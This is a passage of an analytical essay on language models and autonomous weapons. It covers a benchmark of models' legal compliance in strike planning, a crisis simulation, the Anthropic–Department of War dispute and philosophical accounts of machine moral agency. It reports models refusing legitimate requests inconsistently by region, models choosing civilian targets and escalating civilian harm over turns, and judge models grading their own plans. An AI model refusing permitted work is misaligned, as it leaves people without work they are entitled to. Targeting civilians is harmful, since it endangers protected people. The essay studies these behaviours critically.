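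Li and colleagues attribute the refusals to company policies about sensitive current conflicts. That is a reasonable guess, but they could have tested it by setting the same scenario in different regions. Because the prompts used labels such as "Nation A", the models must have recognised the conflicts from other clues. The sample prompt contains several, including T-55 tanks and a dust storm carried by the Harmattan, a West African wind.

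This pattern would be a serious fault in a weapon, because it would protect patients in one country more than patients in another for reasons unrelated to the law. If a governor behaved like this, a lawyer could look for the rule responsible, but with a language model people would notice the problem only if they happened to test both regions.

Unreliable refusals also annoy soldiers with legitimate questions. Writing for the military AI developer EdgeRunner AI, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* for closed military models that never refuse. Such a model might still recommend a lawful plan when an officer asks for a good one. But if an officer wanted an unlawful plan, the model would not stop them, and other people or a separate safeguard would have to intervene.

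### Models grading their own work

Three of the nine models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, also served as the judges, so each had one of the three votes on its own plans. They finished first, second and fourth for compliance, which could reflect their ability, a bias toward plans like their own, or both.

Li and colleagues compared the judges with human experts on 27 scenarios. With the checklists, Claude and GPT-5.4 Pro each agreed with the experts on 25 scenarios and DeepSeek on 23. All three did noticeably worse without them. The published error rates imply that six of the eight mistakes the judges made with the checklists were missed violations, so the compliance scores may be slightly too high.

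None of this could explain the gap between 92% and 31%, but the gap of 3.5 percentage points between Claude and GPT-5.4 Pro is small enough that different judges might reverse it. Using only judges that were not being tested would have avoided the problem.

### Fitting a model into a weapon

A drone whose radio link is jammed can't consult a model on a distant server, so it would need one small enough to carry. Engineers often shrink a model by storing each of its numbers less precisely. Going from 16 bits per number to 4 cuts the memory needed to roughly a quarter. Li and colleagues tried this with the three small models on a gaming laptop:

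| Model | Compliance at 16 bits | Compliance at 8 bits | Compliance at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5% | 27.0% | 14.5% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 35.0% | 23.5% | 12.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.0% | 19.0% | 7.5% |

The tactical quality of the plans also fell, but by less. At 4 bits, the models kept 55% to 79% of their original quality score but only 24% to 38% of their compliance score. The two scales are not strictly comparable, but the pattern is the same for all three models. A compressed model may therefore seem to work reasonably well after losing much of its restraint. The original model's results on the legal tests don't apply to the compressed version, so the tests need to be repeated on any compressed model used in a weapon.

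Compression did not make the models fast enough either. Li and colleagues set a limit of five seconds, which the 4-bit models met in fewer than 15% of scenarios. Llama-3.2-3B took an average of 26.8 seconds per decision at 16 bits and 17.1 seconds at 4 bits. A missile travelling at 270 metres per second covers about 4.6 kilometres in 17.1 seconds.

The absolute figures may already be out of date, since Llama-3.2-3B came out in 2024 and newer small models may do much better. Li and colleagues also compressed only models that were poor at following the law, so their results do not show how much worse compression would make a model that follows it well.

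### What the models did when information was missing

Li and colleagues also deleted or contradicted parts of each scenario. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.84 out of 1 for the tactical quality of its plans when it had all the information, 0.74 with 40% of the details missing, and 0.52 with 60% missing. Contradictory reports lowered its score more than missing details did, to 0.48 at the 40% level.

Once more than 40% of the details were missing, the models did not consistently become more cautious or ask for clarification. They often relied on a simple fact that remained, such as each side's troop numbers. When reports conflicted, they tended to pick one and ignore the other. The governor, by contrast, withholds fire by default. But these scores measure tactics rather than compliance, so they do not show how many more hospitals the models would have attacked.

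Letting a model reason before it answered helped somewhat. Five of the nine models had a built-in reasoning mode, which raised their compliance scores by an average of 3.8 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 94.5%, but Qwen3.5-4B still complied only 42.4% of the time. When reasoning, the models more often checked whether a target was protected. Li and colleagues suggest a simple version of this for military systems, an instruction to list three legal constraints before recommending anything, but they did not test it.

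### Ninety simulated crises

WARBENCH collects one plan per scenario, so it can't detect restraint that weakens as a conflict goes on. An earlier experiment, from October 2025, could detect this because its language models chose actions over many turns. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises in three regions with GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1, which newer models have since replaced.

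All three models chose some civilian targets, and Drinkall reports breach rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, nearly four times Gemini-2.5's average of 0.90. An army choosing between these two models would also be affecting the danger to civilians, perhaps without realising it.

The models also accepted more civilian harm as the crises went on. Drinkall scored each simulation on the civilian casualties that the chosen actions would cause, and the average rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the later ones. Some escalation may be reasonable when an enemy escalates first, since a greater military advantage can justify more incidental harm, but it can't justify aiming at civilians. A model that passes a single-question test may therefore still behave badly later in a conflict.

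The study used ordinary commercial models, and Drinkall does not claim to predict how versions adapted for military use would behave. Its results also can't be compared directly with WARBENCH's to show whether models have improved, because the two used different tasks and scoring.

### When the developer refuses instead of the model

A company can also forbid customers by contract to use its model in weapons. Such a contract does not change what the model does, though people sometimes describe it as the model refusing. In 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, had a dispute over such a contract that reached two federal courts.

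The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of protection for the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions. Other software can detect harmful activity while the model runs, and sometimes intervene. Customers also agree to a usage policy that prohibits certain applications.

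The department used a special version of Claude called Claude Gov. Its monitoring software could record risk scores but not intervene, and Anthropic could not see the scores. The policy for the department prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". The court called this policy "a purely contractual limit", because Anthropic had no technical way to enforce it and could not directly see how the department used the model.

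If someone had connected Claude Gov to an autonomous weapon, the contract would not have stopped the weapon from firing. At most, Anthropic could have complained about a breach, if it had found out. The contract restrained people, so it did not give the machine operational or functional morality.

The same order describes a real case of a model refusing. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which declined some of the agency's requests. Anthropic then worked with the government to make the model usable for the agency's work. Nobody had broken a contract. The refusals were similar to a weapon's false aborts because the requests were legitimate.

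In late 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. Its main reason for keeping the weapons restriction was that it believed Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. Because this reason concerns the model's abilities, it could cease to apply as models improve, unlike an objection to machines that kill.

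On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. The company refused, and President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that he would label the company a supply chain risk, and accused it of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), Anthropic replied that it supported all lawful national security uses apart from the two exceptions. In April the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, also said the company's refusal to authorise those uses by contract had prompted the label.

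Whether the limits amounted to a veto depends on how they would have worked. A term agreed in advance that rules out a whole category of use gives the supplier no say over any particular strike. Anthropic described its exceptions as limits of this kind, on "high-level usage areas". But Emil Michael, a senior defence official, declared that at a meeting in December 2025 the company's leaders had proposed that the department would have to call Anthropic in real time to get an exception to a limit. That would resemble the override in Arkin's design, with a company holding one of the keys. It would work poorly in combat, since the company would know little about the battlefield and might not answer in time. The district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policies.

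### Trained behaviour as a supply risk

The two courts reached different results under different laws. On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. It also ruled that the company was not a supply chain risk as defined in the law before the court. The court stressed that Anthropic could not change or switch off a model once the department had installed it, and that the department and its contractors tested each new model before using it.

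On 25 September, the appeals court voted two to one to uphold a separate exclusion under a broader 2018 law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's opinion that this law covers anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its function, even with good intentions. Anthropic pointed out that it had no remote "kill switch". The majority answered that the company shapes the behaviour of each new version of Claude through training, and that the department could not keep using old versions for ever.

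This reasoning could extend beyond contracts. If training a model can count as manipulating it, a supplier that openly trained its model to refuse attacks on hospitals might also be labelled a risk. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the law covered only deliberate subversion and deception, not a contractor's honest enforcement of limits that the government disliked. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label.

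Any army that buys a model still has reason to share the majority's worry. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The district court's answer to that worry was that the department can test the technology. Testing would probably reveal most refusals, but testers who tried the wrong scenarios could miss some, such as the regional pattern in WARBENCH. A supplier could reduce the worry by publishing what it trains the model to refuse and letting the buyer measure how often it does so.

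Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and it was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed similar rulings.

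Even if Anthropic wins, its contract can restrict only weapons that use its own model. In July 2025 the department also awarded contracts of up to $200 million each to Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors, none of which had ever raised such concerns.

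## Would a weapon that refuses be an ethical agent?

A contract that bans a use restrains the people who signed it, but when a governor vetoes a strike or a language model declines to plan one, the restraint is in the machine. People may then start to credit the machine with doing the right thing. Philosophers call a machine an artificial ethical agent, or artificial moral agent, if the ethical decisions it makes are in some sense its own, but they disagree about what that requires.

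Four machines from earlier sections are useful for comparing their theories:

- a landmine that deactivates itself after a set number of days
- a missile that aborts when it detects an unexpected red cross
- a drone with Arkin's ethical governor, including the module that simulates guilt
- a language model that declines to plan a strike on a hospital and gives its reasons

Each of the four weapons can leave someone unharmed. Hardly anyone would call the mine an ethical agent, so a good theory of ethical agency should explain what the mine lacks and whether the other three have it.

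### Agency without a mind

One permissive account comes from Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*. They set aside free will, mental states and responsibility, and look only at how a system behaves. To be an agent, it must be:

- interactive, which means that it and its surroundings can act on each other
- autonomous, which means that it can change its state without an outside stimulus
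- adaptable, which means that its interactions can change the rules by which its state changes

An agent is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. "Autonomous" has a much weaker meaning here than in "autonomous weapon", since a timer running down is enough to make an agent autonomous.

Whether a system has these properties depends on what the observer takes into account, which Floridi and Sanders call the level of abstraction. A classic example is a machine made of matchboxes and coloured beads that learns to play noughts and crosses. Each box stands for a position in the game, and each bead in it for a possible move. After a defeat, the operator removes a bead for each move the machine made, and after a win adds more. The machine is adaptable to someone who watches many games and sees it learn, but not to someone who looks inside the boxes and sees a fixed rule for moving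 beads.

This is how the four machines look to an observer who cannot see their code:

| Machine | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine with a timer | Yes, it responds to weight | Yes, the timer runs by itself | No |
| Missile that aborts | Yes | Yes | No, if its software is fixed before launch |
| Drone with a governor | Yes | Yes | Yes, unexpected deaths change which weapons it uses |
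| Language model | Yes | Yes, it can work through several steps before answering | Yes, what a user tells it changes its later answers |

The mine and the missile fail, and the other two pass, though the drone passes only to an observer who can't see its code. When Arkin's simulated helicopter stopped using bombs after killing two civilians, a witness on the ground would have seen a machine that had changed its behavior. An engineer with the code would have seen a running total pass a limit, much like the beads in the matchboxes, so the drone is a moral agent only to the witness.

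Floridi and Sanders accept that the answer varies with the level of abstraction, but they don't think every level is equally suitable. For a weapon, the suitable level surely includes the code, because lawyers have to review a weapon before soldiers use it, and Arkin wanted people to be able to inspect every constraint. At that level the drone is not an agent. The language model is still one for practical purposes, because nobody can work out what it will refuse by reading its billions of parameters. If researchers learned to do so, the model would stop being a moral agent without having changed. This strange result suggests that the theory measures something other than what people usually mean by moral agency.

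Floridi and Sanders call an agent morally good if all its actions stay within a threshold that people set. For a weapon, the threshold might be zero strikes on working hospitals. The account is useful in practice because an inquiry could identify a machine as the source of a harm, and correct or scrap it, without first settling whether it has a mind. But an inquiry can do the same with a faulty brake without calling the brake a moral agent. Brey (2014) prefers to describe the moral role of artefacts without that label, which seems a clearer way to talk about the missile.

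### Acting on reasons

For the philosopher Catrin Misselhorn, a functional moral agent must act without anyone operating it, and it must act on moral reasons. A tradition going back to David Hume treats a reason as a belief combined with an attitude in favour of something. For example, a pilot breaks off an attack because she believes that the building is a hospital and wants to spare the patients. A machine can qualify without conscious beliefs or desires, as long as it has internal states that play the same role. Misselhorn doesn't hold such a machine responsible for what it does.

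The mine's timer tracks only the date, and nothing in the mine represents a person, a building or a harm. The missile has a state that represents a red cross, but that state leads to only one response and the missile has little else to weigh against it, so the response seems more like a reflex than an action taken for a reason.

The governor is a surprisingly good candidate for an ethical agent. The statement "the target is close to a cultural landmark" works like a belief, and the prohibition works like a standing attitude against such an attack. The veto depends on both, so removing either would change what the drone does. The governor's reasons are crude, but an engineer can show that they stopped the attack.

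A language model can give much better reasons, but it is harder to show that those reasons caused the refusal. Refusals in WARBENCH varied by region, but a model could explain each one by the danger to civilians without mentioning the region. A tester can check a stated reason by changing the fact it mentions. If a model declines to attack a hospital "because there are patients inside", it should change its answer when told that the hospital has been empty for two years. If it still declines, something other than the patients contributed to the refusal.

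So the governor more plausibly acts on the reasons it reports than the language model does, although the language model can take far more into account. A machine must do both to be an explicit ethical agent in Moor's sense, and none of the four clearly does.

### Rules that come from outside

Hew (2014), in *Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies*, argues that no such machine is a moral agent, however well it behaves. By "moral agent" Hew means something that deserves praise or blame. The argument runs as follows:

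1. A system deserves praise or blame only if its rules, and the mechanisms that supply its rules, do not come entirely from humans outside it.
2. In every machine that people can foresee building, they do come entirely from humans outside it.
3. So no foreseeable machine deserves praise or blame.

Hew starts with a mousetrap. It follows a rule (if the pressure on the trigger passes a threshold, snap shut), but the people who designed, built and set it bear all the responsibility. Hew extends this to other machines by tracing a machine's rules back to whatever supplied them, then to whatever supplied the rules of that source, and so on. If every such chain reaches humans outside the machine after a finite number of steps, the machine is not a moral agent, and those humans are responsible for what it does.

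An engineer set the mine's timer. A training program adjusted the missile's recognition software, but engineers wrote that program. People wrote the governor's constraints directly, and the guilt module changes the drone's options only through a formula that people wrote. A language model's parameters come from training, but people wrote the training program and chose what to reward. Hew says explicitly that a neural network trained by humans does not qualify.

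Making the chain longer does not help either. If a machine builds a machine that builds a machine that builds a mousetrap, the mousetrap is still the same, and Hew thinks the people who started the chain remain responsible for it, however many generations there are.

One objection to Hew is that people get their morality from outside too. Parents, teachers and drill sergeants supply most of a soldier's rules, and nobody thinks this excuses a soldier who shoots a prisoner. Hew answers that an adult in her right mind supplies some of her own rules. This lets the soldier count as an ethical agent, but it needs explaining. If it means that she can revise what she learned in response to experience, a learning machine does some of that as well. Hew objects that the machine's learning program stays fixed. But the soldier did not create her own capacity to learn either. It came largely from evolution,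 which Hew's test ignores because the test counts only human sources.

It would be odd if the same ability to learn counted for a person and against a machine only because of who made it. Ethical agency seems to depend on how much of itself a system can examine and reject, including its standards for changing its mind. Hew comes close to saying this, and allows that a machine might escape the test by rewriting its rules, and the parts that supply them, until nothing of the original remained. In 2014, Hew judged such a machine to be out of reach. The second premise is therefore a forecast about engineering, which could prove wrong while the first premise remains true.

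An army has good reason not to want a weapon that is an ethical agent. Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, distinguishes a weapon that acts autonomously from one that has autonomy. The first works without supervision but stays within its programming, so its operators remain responsible for it. The second could reflect on its instructions and disagree with them, which Bellaby thinks would make it too unpredictable to use.

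People can rely on a missile built to turn away from hospitals because it can't reconsider that rule. A weapon with autonomy in Bellaby's sense could refuse a bad order for its own reasons, but the same ability would let it refuse a good one. It could conclude that the rule protecting hospitals was a mistake and attack. The patients are safer with a missile that lacks this ability.

The word "governor" fits this modest role well. James Watt's governor regulated a steam engine's speed without making the engine prudent, and Arkin's module likewise only holds a drone to laws and orders that other people wrote. Obeying them is good, but they are not the drone's own ethical views, and the module cannot assess whether a rule of engagement is itself unjust.

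### Whether moral judgement fits into a code

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser wanted an objection to autonomous weapons that better technology could not remove. In a 2015 article they offered two. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015) sets out the argument from codifiability like this:

1. An autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgement only if people can codify moral judgement, which means reducing it to an exhaustive list of principles.
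2. People cannot codify moral judgement.
3. So an autonomous weapon cannot exercise moral judgement.

Most of their support is for the second premise. The philosopher John McDowell argued in 1979 that applying any moral code mechanically, however subtle the code, would in some cases strike people as wrong. For a weapon, the burial in an open field and the unmarked car carrying a wounded man are two such cases.

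The argument works against the governor, which cannot judge a case its list doesn't cover. It is irrelevant to the mine and the missile, since nobody designed them to exercise moral judgement. But it fails against the language model, because the first premise is false of machines that learn. Philosophical Disquisitions replied in 2015 that a programmer can have a machine work out its own principles from many cases. A language model can respond to the burial in the open field although no engineer listed it.

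The argument needs some further reason to deny that a language model makes moral judgements, whether or not the billions of numbers in the model count as a code. Someone might insist that they do, because the model is still a program, but then people can codify whatever moral judgement it has, which casts doubt on the second premise. If they don't, the model is an example of a machine that responds to moral features without a code.

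Purves and colleagues also suggested that moral judgement might require conscious experience, practical wisdom, or the kind of tacit know-how that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought no list of instructions could reproduce. The argument from know-how is weaker now, because learned systems do many things that nobody can fully put into instructions. The argument from consciousness has not weakened, but it is a separate argument that would apply just as much to a machine with a perfect moral code.

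### What training leaves uncertain

A more recent argument, in Graff's (2024) *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, addresses learned systems directly. It starts from moral sensitivity, the practical skill of recognising which features of a situation matter morally and how. Nobody can fully write this skill down, people acquire it by guided practice, and it works rather like perception. For example, a good nurse sees that a patient is ashamed without inferring it from a checklist.

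That description might seem to favour machines that learn. Graff draws on the tradition of Aristotle, in which people become just or brave through training and habit. Repeatedly rewarding a model for good answers looks a little like such training.

Graff doubts that the training would take hold in the right way. The main steps of the argument are:

1. Before relying on a system in new moral situations, people need signs that it has understood its lessons, and a good record so far is not enough.
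2. People read those signs, such as the reasons someone gives or the way someone takes correction, against a biology and upbringing that they share.
3. Machines share neither.
4. So people cannot establish in advance that a learned system is morally competent across the full range of situations.

The step about good records draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's point that any finite set of examples fits many different patterns. Graff imagines a care robot that learns to stop a patient from buying bread with gluten. It may instead have learned to stop him from buying anything shaped like bread, and nobody will notice until a shop sells a gluten-free loaf. A weapon could make a similar mistake with far worse results. If nearly all the hospitals in its training footage had ambulances outside, it might learn to spare ambulances rather than hospitals. It would pass every test that used similar footage,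 then attack a hospital whose ambulances were all out on call.

Image classifiers and text generators have done well despite this problem, but Graff gives two reasons why moral learning is harder. First, training data can capture a picture or a conversation fairly completely, but not everything that may matter in a moral situation, such as a history two people share. Second, societies keep changing in ways that no training set covers. The second reason seems especially serious in war, where the enemy is trying to produce situations the weapon has never encountered.

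Graff accepts that a learned system might behave as well as a good person, or better, but concludes that nobody could be confident of this beforehand.

Language models weaken one part of the case. Graff writes that people can correct a person by asking how the victim would feel, but can correct a network only by retraining it on more labelled examples. People can now ask a language model that question, and it will often answer sensibly and change its plan. But its answer is weaker evidence of understanding than a soldier's would be, because a model trained on human writing will learn to talk like someone who understands, whether or not it acts that way. For example, DeepSeek's plan for the battle beside the maternity hospital named the right legal principles but still put the patients at risk.

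This objection still applies to learned systems, then, but as a demand for better evidence. Testers can partly meet that demand by varying the cases widely, for instance by including hospitals without ambulances, instead of relying on the quality of the machine's explanations.

Graff also allows machines into some restricted areas, where an official decides on behalf of a public body and people don't want that official to use personal discretion. One example is disaster triage, where many countries already use checklists to decide which patients to treat first. Graff thinks much of what resists codification comes from friendships and family ties, each of which is unique. A targeting officer usually has no such tie to the people beside a convoy, and the law requires the same standard for all of them.

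The missile that aborts when it detects a red cross fits this description well, since nobody wants an officer to have discretion over bombing a working hospital that has not lost its legal protection. Proportionality decisions fit it badly, because the law leaves them to the commander's judgement. Graff does not discuss MinAI, but this division is close to the one Galliott and Scholz proposed for other reasons.

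### Killing for the right reasons

The other objection by Purves and colleagues grants machines a great deal. Suppose that a weapon's decisions are as good as those of a human soldier. They argue that something would still be wrong with letting it decide whom to kill:

1. Anyone who decides to kill in war should do so for the right reasons.
2. To act for a reason, one must take something to be a reason, which requires attitudes such as beliefs or desires.
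3. A machine has no such attitudes.
4. So there is a serious moral objection to letting a machine decide to kill, even if it always chooses as well as a soldier would.

The first premise has a long history in just war theory, which traditionally requires a right intention. Purves and colleagues support it with two imaginary soldiers. One is a racist who joins a just war for the chance to kill people he hates, but attacks only lawful targets. The other is a sociopath who follows all the rules and feels nothing about the people he kills. Many readers will still be uneasy about an army that deliberately recruits either man.

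Purves and colleagues accept that autonomous weapons could outweigh the objection if they made far fewer mistakes than soldiers.

Of the four machines, only the drone clearly falls under the argument, and only if its software decides to target the convoy. People choose the missile's target, so the missile never decides to kill anyone, and its module can only prevent a death. The mine doesn't decide anything. The language model writes a plan or declines to, and an officer decides what to do next.

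A weapon's ability to refuse doesn't answer this objection, however good that ability becomes. A governor blocks some attacks, but the drone carries out the remaining ones with no more reason than before.

Purves and colleagues acknowledge that the argument also has an awkward consequence for landmines. A mine that could tell soldiers from civilians would choose whom to kill, but not for the right reasons, so it faces an objection that doesn't apply to an ordinary mine, which makes no choice. They reply that sparing civilians would still be a moral improvement, to be weighed against the objection.

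How far the argument applies to machines depends on why motives matter. One reason to keep a racist out of the army is that he will probably do something terrible when nobody is watching. For a machine, thorough testing could address that worry about future conduct. Another reason is that a person who is about to die is owed a decision by someone who understands what a death is, and no test result could satisfy that requirement. But it is unclear how often soldiers meet this standard when they fire artillery at coordinates several kilometres away.

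*Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* replies that the proper comparison is with real soldiers, who only probably act for the right reasons. It therefore ranks a weapon that cannot act for a wrong reason above troops who might. This is a good answer to the case of the racist, since a machine has no hatred to act on. It is a weaker answer to the case of the sociopath, whose fault is that, like the machine, he lacks the right reasons altogether.

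A different reply is that conduct matters more than motive. Philosophical Disquisitions imagines a soldier with sound moral judgement who picks the wrong target 20% of the time because he is slow and makes factual errors. A machine with no moral reasons picks the wrong target 5% of the time. In 1,000 attacks, the soldier would make 200 mistakes and the machine 50. Someone who still preferred the soldier would have to use his motives to justify the 150 extra mistakes to their victims.

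Like Arkin, the philosopher Don Howard asks in *In defense of virtuous autonomous systems* only that a weapon perform better than the average human soldier. He thinks this is plausible because he finds the results of the US Army's survey of its troops in Iraq alarming. Schieman responds that soldiers who break the law nearly always do so despite being able to understand it, and that people should not overlook what being human enables soldiers to do. A soldier who understands the point of a rule may act well in a case the rule never covered. This is a real advantage in conduct, but if it does victims much good, a fair comparison of results should show it.

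The right-reasons argument therefore identifies an ability that weapons lack, which is acting for the right reasons, and it is not clear that better training alone would supply it. But the argument is weak when a weapon makes far fewer mistakes than soldiers do, and it gives very little reason to object to a weapon that can only hold back. Even a soldier who spares a wounded enemy out of laziness has not wronged him, though the soldier deserves no credit.

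### Moral distinctions, blame and wrongs

Much of this disagreement comes from the word "agent", which runs together three questions. Does the machine make moral distinctions? Can anyone fairly blame it? And can anyone wrong it? Philosophers often call something that others can wrong a moral patient. A newborn baby and an adult soldier are useful comparisons:

| | Does it make moral distinctions? | Can anyone fairly blame it? | Can anyone wrong it? |
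|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn baby | No | No | Yes |
| Adult soldier | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mine with a timer | No | No | No |
| Missile that aborts | One or two | No | No |
| Drone with a governor | Several, if its sensors work | No | No |
| Language model | Many, but unreliably | Probably not | Disputed |

Floridi and Sanders, Misselhorn, and Graff focus mainly on moral distinctions, whereas Hew focuses on blame. Hew could therefore agree with nearly everything Misselhorn says about the governor and still deny that it is a moral agent.

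A machine can make moral distinctions without deserving blame for its mistakes. Floridi and Sanders distinguish being the source of a good or bad act from being responsible for it. A search-and-rescue dog can be the source of much good, but nobody would hold it responsible for missing a survivor. Blaming someone in the full sense assumes that they could understand the charge and had a fair chance to act otherwise. A drone can label a building as a hospital and veto an attack without being able to understand an accusation.

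The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that military robots able to tell combatants from noncombatants should also respond appropriately to blame, because they will sometimes make mistakes and need to improve. Arkin's guilt module already does something like this, since an operator's criticism can raise its guilt total and lock a weapon. This could be very useful feedback, but the criticism adjusts the drone just as turning a dial would. The families of the dead would still want to know which people were responsible.

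Bellaby warns that complex learned behaviour makes a weapon seem to reach its own decisions, which gives its operators the illusion that they are not responsible for the harm. Calling the weapon an ethical agent would strengthen that illusion. In *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf asked Floridi and Sanders whether an agent that changes its own programming could free its designer of responsibility. Their own answer, as Hew reports it, was that the designer keeps some responsibility.

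Praise raises the same issue. Purves and colleagues mention a possible "merit gap", in which a weapon performs admirably and there is nobody to reward. But when a missile turns away from a hospital, there is usually someone to reward, such as the official who insisted on the module, the engineer who made it work, or the commander who chose that missile over a cheaper one without it.

Making moral distinctions also doesn't show that anyone can wrong the machine. A newborn makes none, and people can wrong it terribly. People can wrong the machine only if things can go well or badly for it, which probably requires that it can feel something. Nothing in the governor's databases suggests that it can. Two officers who force a conscript to shoot patients against his conscience wrong him as well as the patients, but if they enter their codes and override the governor, they wrong only the patients.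 Similarly, a missile that aborts by diving into a field has not sacrificed itself.

Whether the language model is conscious is harder to judge, because people disagree about what consciousness requires. Its refusals are poor evidence either way. A developer can train a model to decline more or fewer requests, and there is no reason to think this would change whether it feels anything.

A weapon's capacity to deserve blame may still be linked to its capacity to be wronged. Hew reports Sparrow's view that a moral agent must be able to suffer. The idea has some appeal, since it is hard to see how anyone could punish a thing to which nothing matters. If Sparrow is correct, an army could have a weapon that deserved blame for its crimes only by building one that could suffer. The army would then owe the weapon something, and would need a better reason for sending it into battle than that losing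 it would cost less than losing a soldier.

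## Does built-in restraint make autonomous weapons acceptable?

An army can defend an autonomous weapon by its results, even though the weapon deserves no praise for sparing a hospital. Arkin argues that a machine could break the laws of war less often than soldiers do, because it feels no fear or anger and can wait when it is unsure. If so, using it would save civilians.

### Soldiers and machines compared

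Arkin's evidence about soldiers comes mainly from the US Army's 2006 survey of troops in Iraq, in which about 10% reported mistreating noncombatants. The survey covered 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines. More than a third would have allowed torture to save a comrade or obtain important information. On other questions, soldiers and marines differed:

| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
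| Would report a comrade who injured or killed an innocent noncombatant | 55% | 40% |
| Would report a comrade who damaged private property without need | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

The finding that most supports Arkin's argument is that troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to report mistreating noncombatants as those with low levels.

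But "mistreating" here meant needlessly hitting or kicking someone or damaging property. Much of that probably happened at checkpoints and during house searches, where armies wouldn't replace soldiers with missiles. The 10% is also a share of people rather than of attacks, so it can't be compared with a weapon's error rate.

Part of the machine's advantage doesn't depend on autonomy. Pilots who fly armed drones from another country can still be angry, but they are in no physical danger, so they can also wait for a better look instead of shooting first to save themselves.

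Arkin also blames some errors on "scenario fulfilment", people's habit of fitting new information into a story they already believe. His example is the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The crew reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, while the ship's system recorded it climbing. Software can also misidentify aircraft. In 2003 an American Patriot missile system classified a British Tornado jet as an enemy missile, and the Patriot's crew fired, killing both airmen. Neither incident shows how often people or machines make such mistakes.

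Testers could give the same cases to soldiers, to an autonomous weapon, and to soldiers whose weapon can abort an attack, then count both wrongful engagements and lawful attacks withheld. Without the third group, the autonomous weapon might perform better only because it had a good hospital detector, which the soldiers could also have used.

The test would have to be large. If soldiers attacked wrongly in 2% of cases and the machine in 1%, testers would need about 2,300 cases per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. To show with 95% confidence that a machine errs less than once in 1,000 cases, they would need about 3,000 cases with no errors, or about 4,700 with one. The cases would also have to resemble real combat and be independent of one another, which 3,000 variations of the same street scene would not be.

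### Legal review and ASIMOV

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I already obliges states to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper from December 2025, that under this rule reviewers must understand an autonomous weapon well enough to anticipate how it will operate in its normal or expected use. States must also review the weapon again, according to the ICRC, after any modification that alters its function or effects, including changes that come from machine learning.

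Retraining a hospital detector would surely count as such a modification, since it changes which targets the weapon attacks. An army that updates its drones every week would need a large set of test cases it could rerun in days. Switching off a constraint may also count as a modification. If reviewers approved a weapon only because it aborts when it detects a red cross, their approval doesn't cover the weapon without that function.

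States conduct these reviews themselves, and the Protocol does not require them to publish the results. They also assess whether an army could use the weapon lawfully, not whether the weapon would do better than soldiers. A torpedo that cannot recognise a surrendering infantryman could easily pass, because it is not used against infantry. The ICRC considers reviews essential but no substitute for international limits, partly because states disagree about what existing law requires.

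DARPA's ASIMOV programme is trying to develop a scale of ethical difficulty, based on simulated missions that its contractors make harder step by step. A commander could use such a scale to see that a weapon fit for an empty stretch of sea was not fit for a town.

The seven contractors include the arms manufacturers Lockheed Martin, RTX and Saab, as well as the University of New South Wales. When DARPA announced the contracts in 2024, it said the work would be public and that it intended to make the eventual tools available to everyone. The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible." In one publication since then, Arkin and Wagner, working with Lockheed Martin, proposed the score as a method of measurement but reported no results for any weapon.

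Adherence to the commander's intent is a key part of what DARPA wants to measure, and it could conflict with restraint. If an officer intends to destroy the convoy no matter what is beside it, a drone that turns back goes against that intent. A good benchmark would have to reward the drone for turning back. The programme would also do more to settle Arkin's comparison if soldiers attempted the same simulated missions.

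### Dignity

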